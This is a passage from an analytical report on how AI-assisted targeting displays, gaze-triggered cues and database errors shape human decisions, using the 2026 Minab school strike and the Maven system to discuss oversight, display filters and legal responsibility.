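Even if participants saw every cue, they may not have known why it appeared. A box flashed when the commander had not looked at an item for three seconds, but anyone who did not know this rule would naturally think the item was urgent. With two late strikes on the timeline, the software might flash the less dangerous one because the commander had already glanced at the other. A commander who did not know to discount the flash might then deal with the wrong strike first.

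This probably did little harm in the experiment, because the cues were true and concerned events that mattered to the mission. But the designers had decided in advance which events would trigger a cue. In a real operation, a commander who is attending to a late strike has less attention left for something the designers had not listed, such as a report of children beside a vehicle.

This kind of influence would also be hard to reconstruct afterwards. An operator asked why she dealt with one track before another might sincerely answer that it looked more threatening, without knowing that the software had highlighted it. After the Vincennes disaster, investigators could compare the crew's memories with the tapes, but for a display like this one they would also need a record of every cue.

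Operators who know about the cues may find them annoying. In *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026) tested a headset called Scantracker in the control room of Quebec City's airport. It alerted operators to cameras they had neglected, and they could switch the alerts off. Of the four operators who used it, one said it stopped them from neglecting the cameras. Another reported concentrating less on other work because of "constantly waiting for other notifications". On average, the four rated the usefulness of the neglected-camera alerts at only 4 out of 10. Still, they could describe how the tool affected them, which can help its designers improve it.

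A designer could keep the cues small and unobtrusive but still explain in training what triggers them. Researchers could easily test whether this would reduce the benefit by telling half the participants how the cues work.

### Adding sound

A visual cue on the map is little use to a commander who is looking at the tabletop. Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026), in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, tried to solve this by adding a beep and a spoken message. Thirty-five people did one trial with visual cues alone and one with sound as well. Scores were about 9 points higher with sound, which was barely statistically significant (p = .049). The follow-up had no unaided trial, so it can't confirm the original gain.

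In the trial with sound, participants noticed 64% of major events before any cue appeared, compared with 46% in the other trial. The difference is odd because the sound for an event had not yet played when they noticed it. The researchers suggest that earlier sounds had made people more alert, but they did not measure alertness. People may also have learned from the beeps to check the map more often.

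The follow-up also used a stricter rule, under which the software added a cue if the commander had looked at an event but not acted on it. This would help someone who had looked at the event without taking it in. These cues were about equally common with and without sound, even though people noticed more events when there was sound. Jei and colleagues conclude that noticing events sooner did not lead to faster decisions.

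A rule based on action also has a weakness, because doing nothing is sometimes right. The participant who checked the map after losing a drone said that if the area was not critical, they could leave it alone. The stricter rule could flag that sound decision as an oversight and interrupt the commander. The researchers now want the software to recommend actions as well, which would bring back the risk of automation bias.

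### Adding a cue and removing an item

Other gaze-triggered tools have had mixed results. Marois and colleagues describe EyeFrame, which put a red frame around the most neglected of several maps in a simulated search and rescue. People saved more targets with it, especially when supervising more than six search vehicles. An earlier version of Scantracker sped up visual search in a simulated surveillance task, but people detected no more incidents.

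One likely reason for the difference is that the software in the convoy simulation had a record of every destroyed drone and failed link, so it could point to the event itself. Scantracker detects only that nobody has looked at a camera for a while, and it may send the operator to a picture of an empty corridor. A real command system would usually detect a failed link, but it might not recognise a child in a video.

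Adding a cue, like highlighting, is safer than removing an item because the commander still has the ordinary map, including the destroyed drone, if the tracker wrongly registers a look. But extra cues take attention, and several boxes flashing at once would recreate the clutter that the three-second rule was meant to prevent.

The advantage also shrinks if people start to depend on the cues. In *Improving Pilot Situational Awareness Using a Gaze-Based Assisted Adaptive Interface*, Michanetzi, Fotopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested 34 people, mostly students, who flew a simulated aircraft while watching for objects on a moving map. The software drew a white ring around any object they had not looked at by the time it reached the centre. Half the participants found more objects with the rings, but 39% found more without them. Participants said knowing the software would flag whatever they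 missed let them concentrate on flying, though some missed rings when they were busy.

Relying on the rings this way makes sense while they work, but it also leads to omission errors. A pilot who has stopped scanning the map would be worse off after a tracker failure than one who never had the rings. Experiments with two short trials can't measure this effect. Researchers would have to let people use the cues for weeks, then switch them off without warning and count what they missed.

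## The 2026 Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. According to officials, the main US target database still listed the site as a military facility, although an analyst had noted its change of use in a separate tool in 2019. The staff choosing targets in Iran used the Maven Smart System, a far more powerful display than the one in the convoy simulation. But some of the records behind Maven were years out of date, while the simulation software had a correct record of every event it warned about.

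The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and had not published its findings by late October. Satellite images and video show what happened to the site, but most of what is known about the targeting process comes from unnamed officials who described the inquiry to reporters.

### What Maven puts in front of targeting staff

The software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports. It grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme whose markings Frame and colleagues imitated in their surveillance experiment. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the system.

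Before the war, Maven suggested targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. It can also help staff choose how to attack each target, taking account of fuel and munitions. A reviewer therefore sees a site with exact coordinates and a rank, which may make it look more thoroughly checked than it is. The coordinates can be accurate to the metre even when the description of the building is ten years old.

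A commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, still has to approve each target after staff nominate it and legal advisers review it. US doctrine also provides for "target vetting", a check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but this step is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

### The pace of the first day

The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces hit more than 3,000 targets over the first few days, according to the Wall Street Journal. By 11 March the total was 5,500, an average of about 460 a day. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

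Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, said AI tools could turn processes that used to take hours or days "into seconds". Checking whether a building is still a barracks may not speed up as much. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If ten reviewers (an invented number) worked around the clock for 48 hours on 1,000 targets, they would have about 29 minutes for each. That would be long enough to search for a school on a public map, but probably not to study every site in detail.

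### What happened in Minab

The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., an hour after the bombing of Iran began. A father, Abdollah Karyanipak, gave a later time. He said he reached the school around 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. It was a school day, and between 170 and 264 pupils were present, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

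The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Eight munitions experts reviewed a video that appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US strike hit the school with two cruise missiles, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In March, President Trump suggested without evidence that Iran might have been responsible. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the military has not formally accepted responsibility.

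Counts of the dead vary. Early counts came mostly from Iranian state media, including one quoted in the CNN report *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, made its own count by identifying victims by name and reconstructing family trees.

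| Source of the figure | Killed | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 | Many of them children |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen and colleagues | At least 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| UN and Iranian officials, in Livingstone | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Pupils, teachers and parents |
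| UN fact-finding mission, in EconoTimes | 157 | 123 of them children |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | At least 95 others wounded |

The best-supported figure is 157, because the mission and Airwars both reached it after months of work, though they may have shared some sources. One report gives 168 as the total and another gives it as the number of children, so somebody probably mislabelled it.

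### A note in the wrong tool

The school building once stood inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Publicly available satellite images show a single compound in 2013. By early 2016, a wall separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrances. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. An image from December 2025 appears to show many people playing in the yard, according to Yuan (2026), who summarised a CNN report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

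What happened inside the US military is less certain. Officials told reporters in June that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database staff use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources gave a similar account in September.

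The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Every target has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. One person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that for Minab, the responsible agency was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency.

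The Minab analyst did type the report in, unlike the clerk in the invented helicopter case, but the effect was the same for someone looking at the target database. The reviewer had even less reason to suspect a gap than the air-defence operator did, because the Minab entry was definite but wrong. The operator's screen read "unknown", which at least gave her a reason to ask.

Reports disagree about how old the data were. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, while CNN's sources said that some targets, including the school, relied on information about ten years old. An image from before the wall went up would have given a reviewer no clue. But one from 2019 would have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area, so a reviewer who had it must have overlooked them or accepted the label without checking the image. In that case, newer images alone would not have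 prevented the strike.

Early accounts also differed about how the building was labeled. In March one person told the Washington Post that it was on the list as a factory, while another said there was an arms depot in the area that might have been the intended target. Only the unpublished inquiry can show which of these descriptions, if either, the reviewers saw on their screens.

### Where a reviewer could have caught it

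| Check | What it would have put before the reviewer | What officials say happened |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat reviews after 2019 | The existing entry, with imagery of uncertain date | Nobody corrected the entry |
| Warnings in the targeting software | A notice that the data needed checking again | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Optional target vetting | The evidence behind the entry | Not known whether it took place |
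| Assessment by civilian-harm specialists | Signs of civilian life at the site | It did not take place |
| Review one or two days before the strike | The planned target, with a comparison of old and new images only on request | Not known whether anyone asked for one |

The repeat reviews may have done harm. A U.S. Senate letter of 24 July complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If a display shows the date of an entry's last review but not the date of its evidence, each careless review makes old information look newer.

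Three sources told CNN that alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged the intelligence on Iran as needing to be rechecked, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of them said senior commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency". If these sources are right, the platform showed that the data was old but not that there was a school at the site.

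These alerts applied to a large part of the target list, and an alert on hundreds of entries does little to help analysts find the dangerous one. The controllers of Apollo 12 had a similar problem when all their alarm lights came on together. Analysts could not update everything in time, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened US forces. This order made sense because a launcher can move overnight. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same, and when the war began analysts had still not updated many of the "lower-level" targets, including the school.

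In the last review, a reviewer who noticed something odd could ask for software to compare satellite images of the site pixel by pixel, but without that comparison the reviewer had little reason to think anything was odd. In 1998, Woods and colleagues had raised the same problem with information on request. Running the comparison automatically on every fixed target would have avoided the problem, but it would also have produced many alerts about new sheds and parked lorries.

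If the officials' account of Minab is correct, nobody choosing targets saw the 2019 note. In Uruzgan, by contrast, the analysts' report of children reached the drone crew within minutes, but people then weakened it as they passed it on.

### Old data, software or haste

There is a good case that people, rather than AI, made the original mistake that led to the strike. Albergotti argues that analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and that AI could have caught both. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that officials told the New York Times the cause was probably "human error in wartime" rather than new technology. A former senior defence official said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the US had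 planned for a war with Iran for decades.

Albergotti was writing in March, but by September Bloomberg's sources were saying that Maven had recommended the site for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The two accounts are compatible. Maven's recommendation repeated an old database error, and staff may have taken the recommendation as evidence that someone or something had checked the site. This would be automation bias, as in Skitka's experiment, but the students there had instruments that showed the aid was wrong, and the Minab reviewers may have had no comparable way to check.

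Whether US forces would have hit the school without Maven can only be inferred. Planners in earlier wars also worked from old target lists, but they took hours to do what now takes minutes. A slower process might have left a low-priority site off the first day's list, allowing more time to update its entry, or it might equally have made no difference.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, though this was not a finding of the inquiry. Cooper had said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot, and no published report contradicts him. But a person can make the final decision without seeing anything on the screen that would lead them to reject the target. The public does not know who approved the target, what that person saw, or how long they spent on it.

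Haste is a good explanation for why commanders bypassed the warnings. According to CNN's sources, Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets just before the war and for weeks afterwards. But haste cannot explain why the database was wrong, because the note had been in the other tool since 2019, mostly in peacetime. The planning also took weeks, as a U.S. Senate letter of 13 July noted. Retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

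Staff cuts removed one of the few groups whose job was to look for civilians. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and the Pentagon took such specialists off the teams that develop targets, according to a U.S. Senate letter of April 2026. Central Command had pressed to keep its full team (Defense One, 2026). *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the wider programme, which began in 2022, called for live maps of where civilians were before an attack.

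Bloomberg's sources said no specialist assessed the Minab site, and linked this to the cuts. A specialist would plausibly have found the school, since Amnesty International USA says that it and several news organisations promptly verified after the attack that the building had been a school for years. However, a team of ten facing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, and could have missed this one too. A specialist's advantage is asking who uses a building, whereas a reviewer who sees it labelled as military might only confirm that the coordinates match.

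Based on the public evidence, the uncorrected entry seems to have been the main cause, and haste seems to have been the main reason nobody caught it at the end. The staff cuts and misplaced trust in Maven probably made people less likely to catch it, but the evidence for each comes from a few people whose testimony nobody outside the inquiry can check.

### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises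 a strike.

Some of the new checks should show reviewers facts they would otherwise miss. If public maps show a school where the database lists a naval base, a flag gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the entry, which the general warnings before the war did not. The checks also don't require anyone to suspect an error first. An enemy could label a base as a school on a public map, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal.

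The flags also work as a filter, because reviewers will spend their time on the flagged sites. Suppose 10 of 1,000 listed targets are really in civilian use, and the software flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (These rates are invented.) Reviewers would get about 58 flags, 8 of them correct. The remaining 942 or so targets would include two civilian sites, which might get less attention than before because the software hadn't flagged them. The checks would still be worth having if they saved eight sites out of ten, but reviewers would need to know that "no flag" can mean either that recent evidence supports the label or that there was no recent evidence to compare.

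A display could show that difference with a short line beside each target, such as "newest image 2019; entry last corrected 2012; two databases not searched". Published accounts do not cover whether the revised Maven shows anything like this, whether a commander can still bypass a flag, or whether a commander who does must record a reason. Since commanders reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings, the rules for bypassing flags may matter more than how well the software detects inconsistencies.

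Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself, so a person has to enter each correction. This limit is sensible, because software that could rewrite the record might also introduce errors that everyone downstream would trust. But if an analyst clears a flag by dropping a site from one day's list without correcting the database, the same wrong entry can come back in the next list.

Some other changes went in the opposite direction. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had shrunk from 40 staff to nine by the end of 2025, and The Intercept reported in July that it still had nine. The Pentagon had also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The remaining staff may not investigate Minab, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). An assistant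 might help nine people do more, but it would have fewer records to draw on. At a hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Maven's earlier record in Somalia and Syria

One strike cannot show whether Maven generally makes such errors more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars published in November, examines Maven's early use in Somalia. It reports that civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI there, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm.

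The US military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, so the analysis has to rely on timing. The journalist Katrina Manson reported in her book *Project Maven* that the software arrived at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Comparing civilian harm before and after that date provides a rough test of the claim that AI made strikes safer. If AI had greatly reduced civilian deaths, some improvement should appear in the record.

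The timing is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase. More strikes, different targets or looser rules for approving attacks could produce the same pattern, and an official who worked on Maven told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Without a list of the strikes that used the software, nobody outside the military can compare them with other strikes. The early version also mainly detected objects in drone video, so its record is weak evidence about the target rankings of 2026.

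Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which the software did detect something that people had missed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven picked out a vehicle near the compound, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon has never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but did not show the commander who was inside.

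## Who sets the display and who answers for the decision

US policy does not settle who should have chosen whatever appeared on the screen of the person who approved the Minab target. The main directive on autonomy in weapons requires an interface that trained operators can understand, but it has no rule on filters, default settings or sensors that track the operator. Whoever builds, buys or configures the software makes those choices, often long before anyone uses it to approve a strike.

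### What US policy requires of an interface

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

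The directive requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by indicating which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. The interface must also give "transparent" feedback on the system's status, where the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required "traceable" feedback, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

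In the invented air-defence case, a console could meet all three requirements even while a filter blocked the helicopter pilot's report. The operator would know what every button did, and the system would correctly report that it was working. Another clause comes closer to covering this problem because it requires data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand, audit and explain, but those personnel could be engineers ashore rather than the operator.

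Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not define an appropriate level of judgement or name anyone to decide it. The level could reasonably be left open, since a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles allows far less time for judgement than a strike planned over a week. But then someone has to set the level for each system. Senior officials must check it for many autonomous weapons, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review.

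### Software that recommends but does not fire

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that uses autonomy to cue potential targets to operators or to prioritize selected targets. The same ranking software could therefore be covered in a missile battery's console but not on a planner's laptop. Maven is probably not covered, because staff use it to choose targets that other units then attack, though a lawyer could argue that it is part of the weapon.

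Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target. If software proposes 1,000 sites and an officer approves them, the officer has formally selected every one, even though the software determined which sites the officer considered. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-run sequence, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would bring decision support under the directive, but it might then be unclear after every routine database update whether the weapon needs new tests.

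Wider coverage would still leave a gap, because the directive is mainly meant to stop weapons from hitting things that commanders did not intend to hit. At Minab, as far as anyone outside the inquiry knows, the missiles hit a site that staff had chosen based on a false description. A more useful provision now applies only to autonomous weapons under senior review, and requires officials to verify, before such a weapon enters service, that someone is monitoring changes in its data inputs. Applied to targeting displays, it would require someone to check whether the database was still current.

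### A revision due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. On 16 September Oliverio still cited the 2023 version as the department's rule, and no replacement seems to have appeared publicly since.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and who would deal with civilian harm from such systems (Gallego, 2026). The answer may lie in a separate policy on AI in national security systems generally, which the memorandum also orders. That policy would suit decision support better than a directive about weapons.

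The memorandum also states that no company should be able to "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could cut a display filter's default range from 50 kilometres to 30 by changing one character of code, and that could hide an approaching aircraft. The memorandum does not define "materially", so a contract would have to state that changes to filters and rankings count.

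Congress may add its own rule. A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not spell out what human judgement would look like. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, but this would probably not cover a case in which a display hid a fact and a person then fired an ordinary missile.

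### The standard, the strategy and the British policy

MIL-STD-1472 is the US military's design standard for human engineering, covering controls, labels, alarms and screens. Its long-standing advice is to limit a display to the information the user needs for an action or decision, and to present it in a form the user can apply directly. An altitude graph on Vincennes would have fit the advice about form better than a number the crew had to remember. Limiting the information helps reduce clutter, but someone has to know in advance what the user will need, which Woods and colleagues thought was often impossible.

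The US military AI strategy published in January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows around AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that the strategy "apparently" dropped the human-judgement requirement. The requirement probably still stands, because omitting it from a strategy does not cancel the directive that set it. The more practical effect on displays may come from the redesigned workflows, which can remove a step that looked like delay but was the point where a second person read the evidence.

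Britain's JSP 936 governs AI across the Ministry of Defence, so it applies to a targeting display whether or not the display counts as a weapon. It calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website. The website's article on command responsibility compares this wording with the American and NATO versions and concludes that the same law underlies all three. It also offers five draft procedures for units to use until formal doctrine appears. Units are a sensible place to start because many filters are set at unit level.

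| Rule | Open question about filters and defaults | Open question about monitoring the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Who decides what an operator needs to see? | May a weapon's display change with the operator's brain signals? |
| MIL-STD-1472 | Who decides what is necessary when the situation is unfamiliar? | Does a stressed operator need less information, or the same information in another form? |
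| 2026 AI strategy | Which checks should survive a faster workflow? | Should staff who work more slowly under stress get more time? |
| JSP 936 | How much can a filter hide before oversight stops being appropriate? | Can the overseer refuse a change to the display? |

Better-worded guidelines would help only if projects followed them. A congressional watchdog reported in October that military AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's existing AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

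### Five candidates for setting the display

Designers have time to test a display on many crews before anyone's life depends on it. Most operators under pressure will use the default, so it makes sense for people who have studied it to set it. But designers can test only the situations they think of, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms for disaster response, argues that their early choices tend to become fixed procedure. Designers can reduce the risk by choosing settings that err toward showing too much. One tumour-detection system directs pathologists to suspicious parts of an image and uses a threshold that misses as few tumours as possible, even if this lowers overall accuracy somewhat. If none of the marked areas contains a tumour, the pathologist can be fairly confident that the rest of the image doesn't either.

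The procuring authority can refuse to pay for a bad system. It can also keep settings the same across a fleet, so that sailors who change ships do not have to learn a new screen. But it works slowly and far from the fighting, and its staff are under pressure over cost and schedule. A contract that required the supplier to pass a test with planted facts, and to seek approval for later changes to the filters, would stay useful longer than one that fixed the layout in detail, which might be out of date on delivery.

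A commander knows things that neither office can know, for example that friendly helicopters are returning tonight by an unusual route. The commander also gives the order and may have to answer for it. But commanders also have the most to gain from a screen that lets the operation proceed, and senior commanders reportedly bypassed the data warnings before Minab. A filter that expires after each operation and carries the commander's name would let commanders use their local knowledge and make misuse easier to find.

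Some software already gives users this sort of control. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports Palantir's claim that its MetaConstellation platform notifies users when data meet rules they have written. This lets a unit adapt the alerts to its mission, but a unit that writes a rule for vehicles and none for children will get no alerts about children.

Operators know which sensor has been unreliable all night and which question they are trying to answer. Evidence from civil aviation suggests that professionals value this kind of control. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots choose alternative airports in simulated emergencies. One version of the software recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight but gave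 no recommendations.

The pilots accepted the continuous version better, and it led them to think further beyond the system's limits. Their comments favoured quick help with gathering information over recommendations, so they seemed to want software that collected the facts and left more of the reasoning to them. They decided faster when they had the continuous markings and the recommendations together. These results are only indirect evidence about hiding information, because every version listed the surrounding airports and offered the raw reports.

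An air-defence operator with ninety seconds has no time to adjust her display. If she has adjusted it earlier, the person who relieves her may inherit a screen arranged to her preferences. She could choose her settings before the watch and have one button that restores the standard view, but she would be choosing in a quiet period and, as the Swedish radar test suggests, might turn off a filter that she would want during an attack.

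Adaptive software is the only candidate that can adjust the display within seconds throughout a watch. But it cannot be held responsible for the result, and people still have to choose its goals, as flight controllers did for Vista's utilities. It is also hard to test, because Directive 3000.09 provides for extra tests of each new "operating state", and even a dozen items that software can show or hide give thousands of versions. Restricting the software to four or five tested layouts, and to mild changes such as dimming, would make testing practical but give up much of its flexibility.

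### A minimum that nobody may hide

These five differ mostly in what they know and when they can act, which is a good reason to divide the settings among them. One possible division is:

| Setting | Who chooses it | Who may change it during an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Protected minimum | Procuring authority, after tests with operators | Nobody |
| Standard layout | Designer | Operator |
| Mission filters, such as which senders appear | Commander, for one operation | Commander, by name |
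| Extra detail | Operator | Operator |
| Temporary dimming or postponement | Adaptive software, using tested layouts | Operator, with one button |

For air defence, the protected minimum might include whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, the best evidence against its current label, and the number of items that filters have hidden. For a fixed target, it might include the date of the newest image and any disagreement between databases.

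The minimum has to stay short. If each line takes three seconds to read, four lines use 12 of the operator's 90 seconds and fifteen lines use 45. Every office with a bad incident in its past will want to add a line. A fixed limit, under which each new line must replace an old one, would force those offices to argue about priorities before an attack so that the operator doesn't have to sort them out during it.

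Choosing the lines is difficult because nobody knows in advance which fact will matter. The helicopter's broken transponder would probably not have made anyone's list. The most valuable lines may therefore be the ones about gaps, such as "14 messages hidden" or "two databases not searched", which are useful even when the designer doesn't know what the hidden messages contain. But an operator who sees "14 messages hidden" every night will soon stop noticing it. A count of messages about the selected track hidden in the last two minutes would be more informative, if the software could match messages to tracks.

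### Judged on the information available

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Commanders are judged largely on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. This is fair, because Captain Rogers had a few minutes to decide and did not have the tapes his investigators later used.

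A display changes what is reasonably available, so a filter can affect both the decision and the blame for it. Suppose the air-defence operator shoots down the friendly helicopter. Where the pilot's report was makes a large difference:

| Where the report was | Could she have used it in ninety seconds? | Who has most to explain |
|---|---|---|
| On screen with four other messages | Probably | The operator |
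| On screen with 300 other messages | Probably not | The operator on paper, but in fairness whoever let 300 through |
| Two menus down | Only if she suspected it existed | The designer, and perhaps the operator |
| Blocked by a filter | No | Whoever set the filter |

These differences create incentives to show operators too little or too much. A commander who filters heavily will know less, and can later truthfully claim not to have known. A designer who shows everything can say the report was on the screen, leaving the operator to explain why she did not read 300 messages. Judging a display only by whether an item appeared would encourage designers to show everything, so investigators should ask whether a trained person could have found and used the item in the time available.

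What was feasible also depends on the person's role. The operator could not have searched for the report in ninety seconds, but a staff officer could have checked the day before whether the filter would block that ground station. It is hard to say that a programmer who chose a default two years earlier planned the attack, and much easier to say it of a commander who approved the filters for that night's operation. This is a legal reason to make commanders sign for mission filters, as well as the practical one that they know the mission.

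Under the protocol, a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, must also be treated as civilian in case of doubt. This rule protects people only if the person deciding knows there is reason for doubt. The Minab entry listed the site as military, so a reviewer who saw nothing else would have seen no reason for doubt.

The separate doctrine of command responsibility may not help much here. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An operator who honestly mistakes a helicopter for an enemy has usually committed no crime, although some war-crimes judgments have treated recklessness as enough. If the subordinate committed no crime, the commander is not liable under this doctrine, even if the commander's own filter caused the mistake.

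A commander who bypassed a warning, even one as vague as the alerts before Minab, would find it hard to claim later that there was no reason to check. This could lead commanders to prefer displays with fewer warnings. Armed forces could counter that by requiring a written reason for switching a warning off, just as for overriding one.

States and individuals can also answer for a decision outside criminal law. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its forces do, whichever officer or office made the mistake. A service can also reprimand people who committed no crime, as McChrystal did after Uruzgan. If services also treated a badly chosen filter as a failure of duty, the people who set filters would have more reason to choose them carefully.

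### What an approval proves

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation, especially when supervising several systems at once. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

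Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that such speed makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. According to Oliverio, he also called for special training for targeting staff.

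Mysyshyn is right that an approval by itself is weak evidence of human control, but a quick decision is also weak evidence that control is missing. Some of the hours that AI saves were probably spent waiting for files or retyping coordinates, and cutting those tasks doesn't harm anyone's judgement. A crew under missile attack may also protect more people by deciding quickly. A better sign of control is whether reviewers ever reject a recommendation, and whether they reject the right ones. Unless errors are planted to test the reviewer, 500 approvals in a row could mean either that the list was excellent or that the reviewer wasn't checking it.

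Longo, drawing on other researchers, says an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. An officer with a veto but no evidence has the power but lacks the knowledge. Such a person can become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure in the larger system. The reviewer of the Minab target may be in that position, though nobody outside the inquiry can tell.

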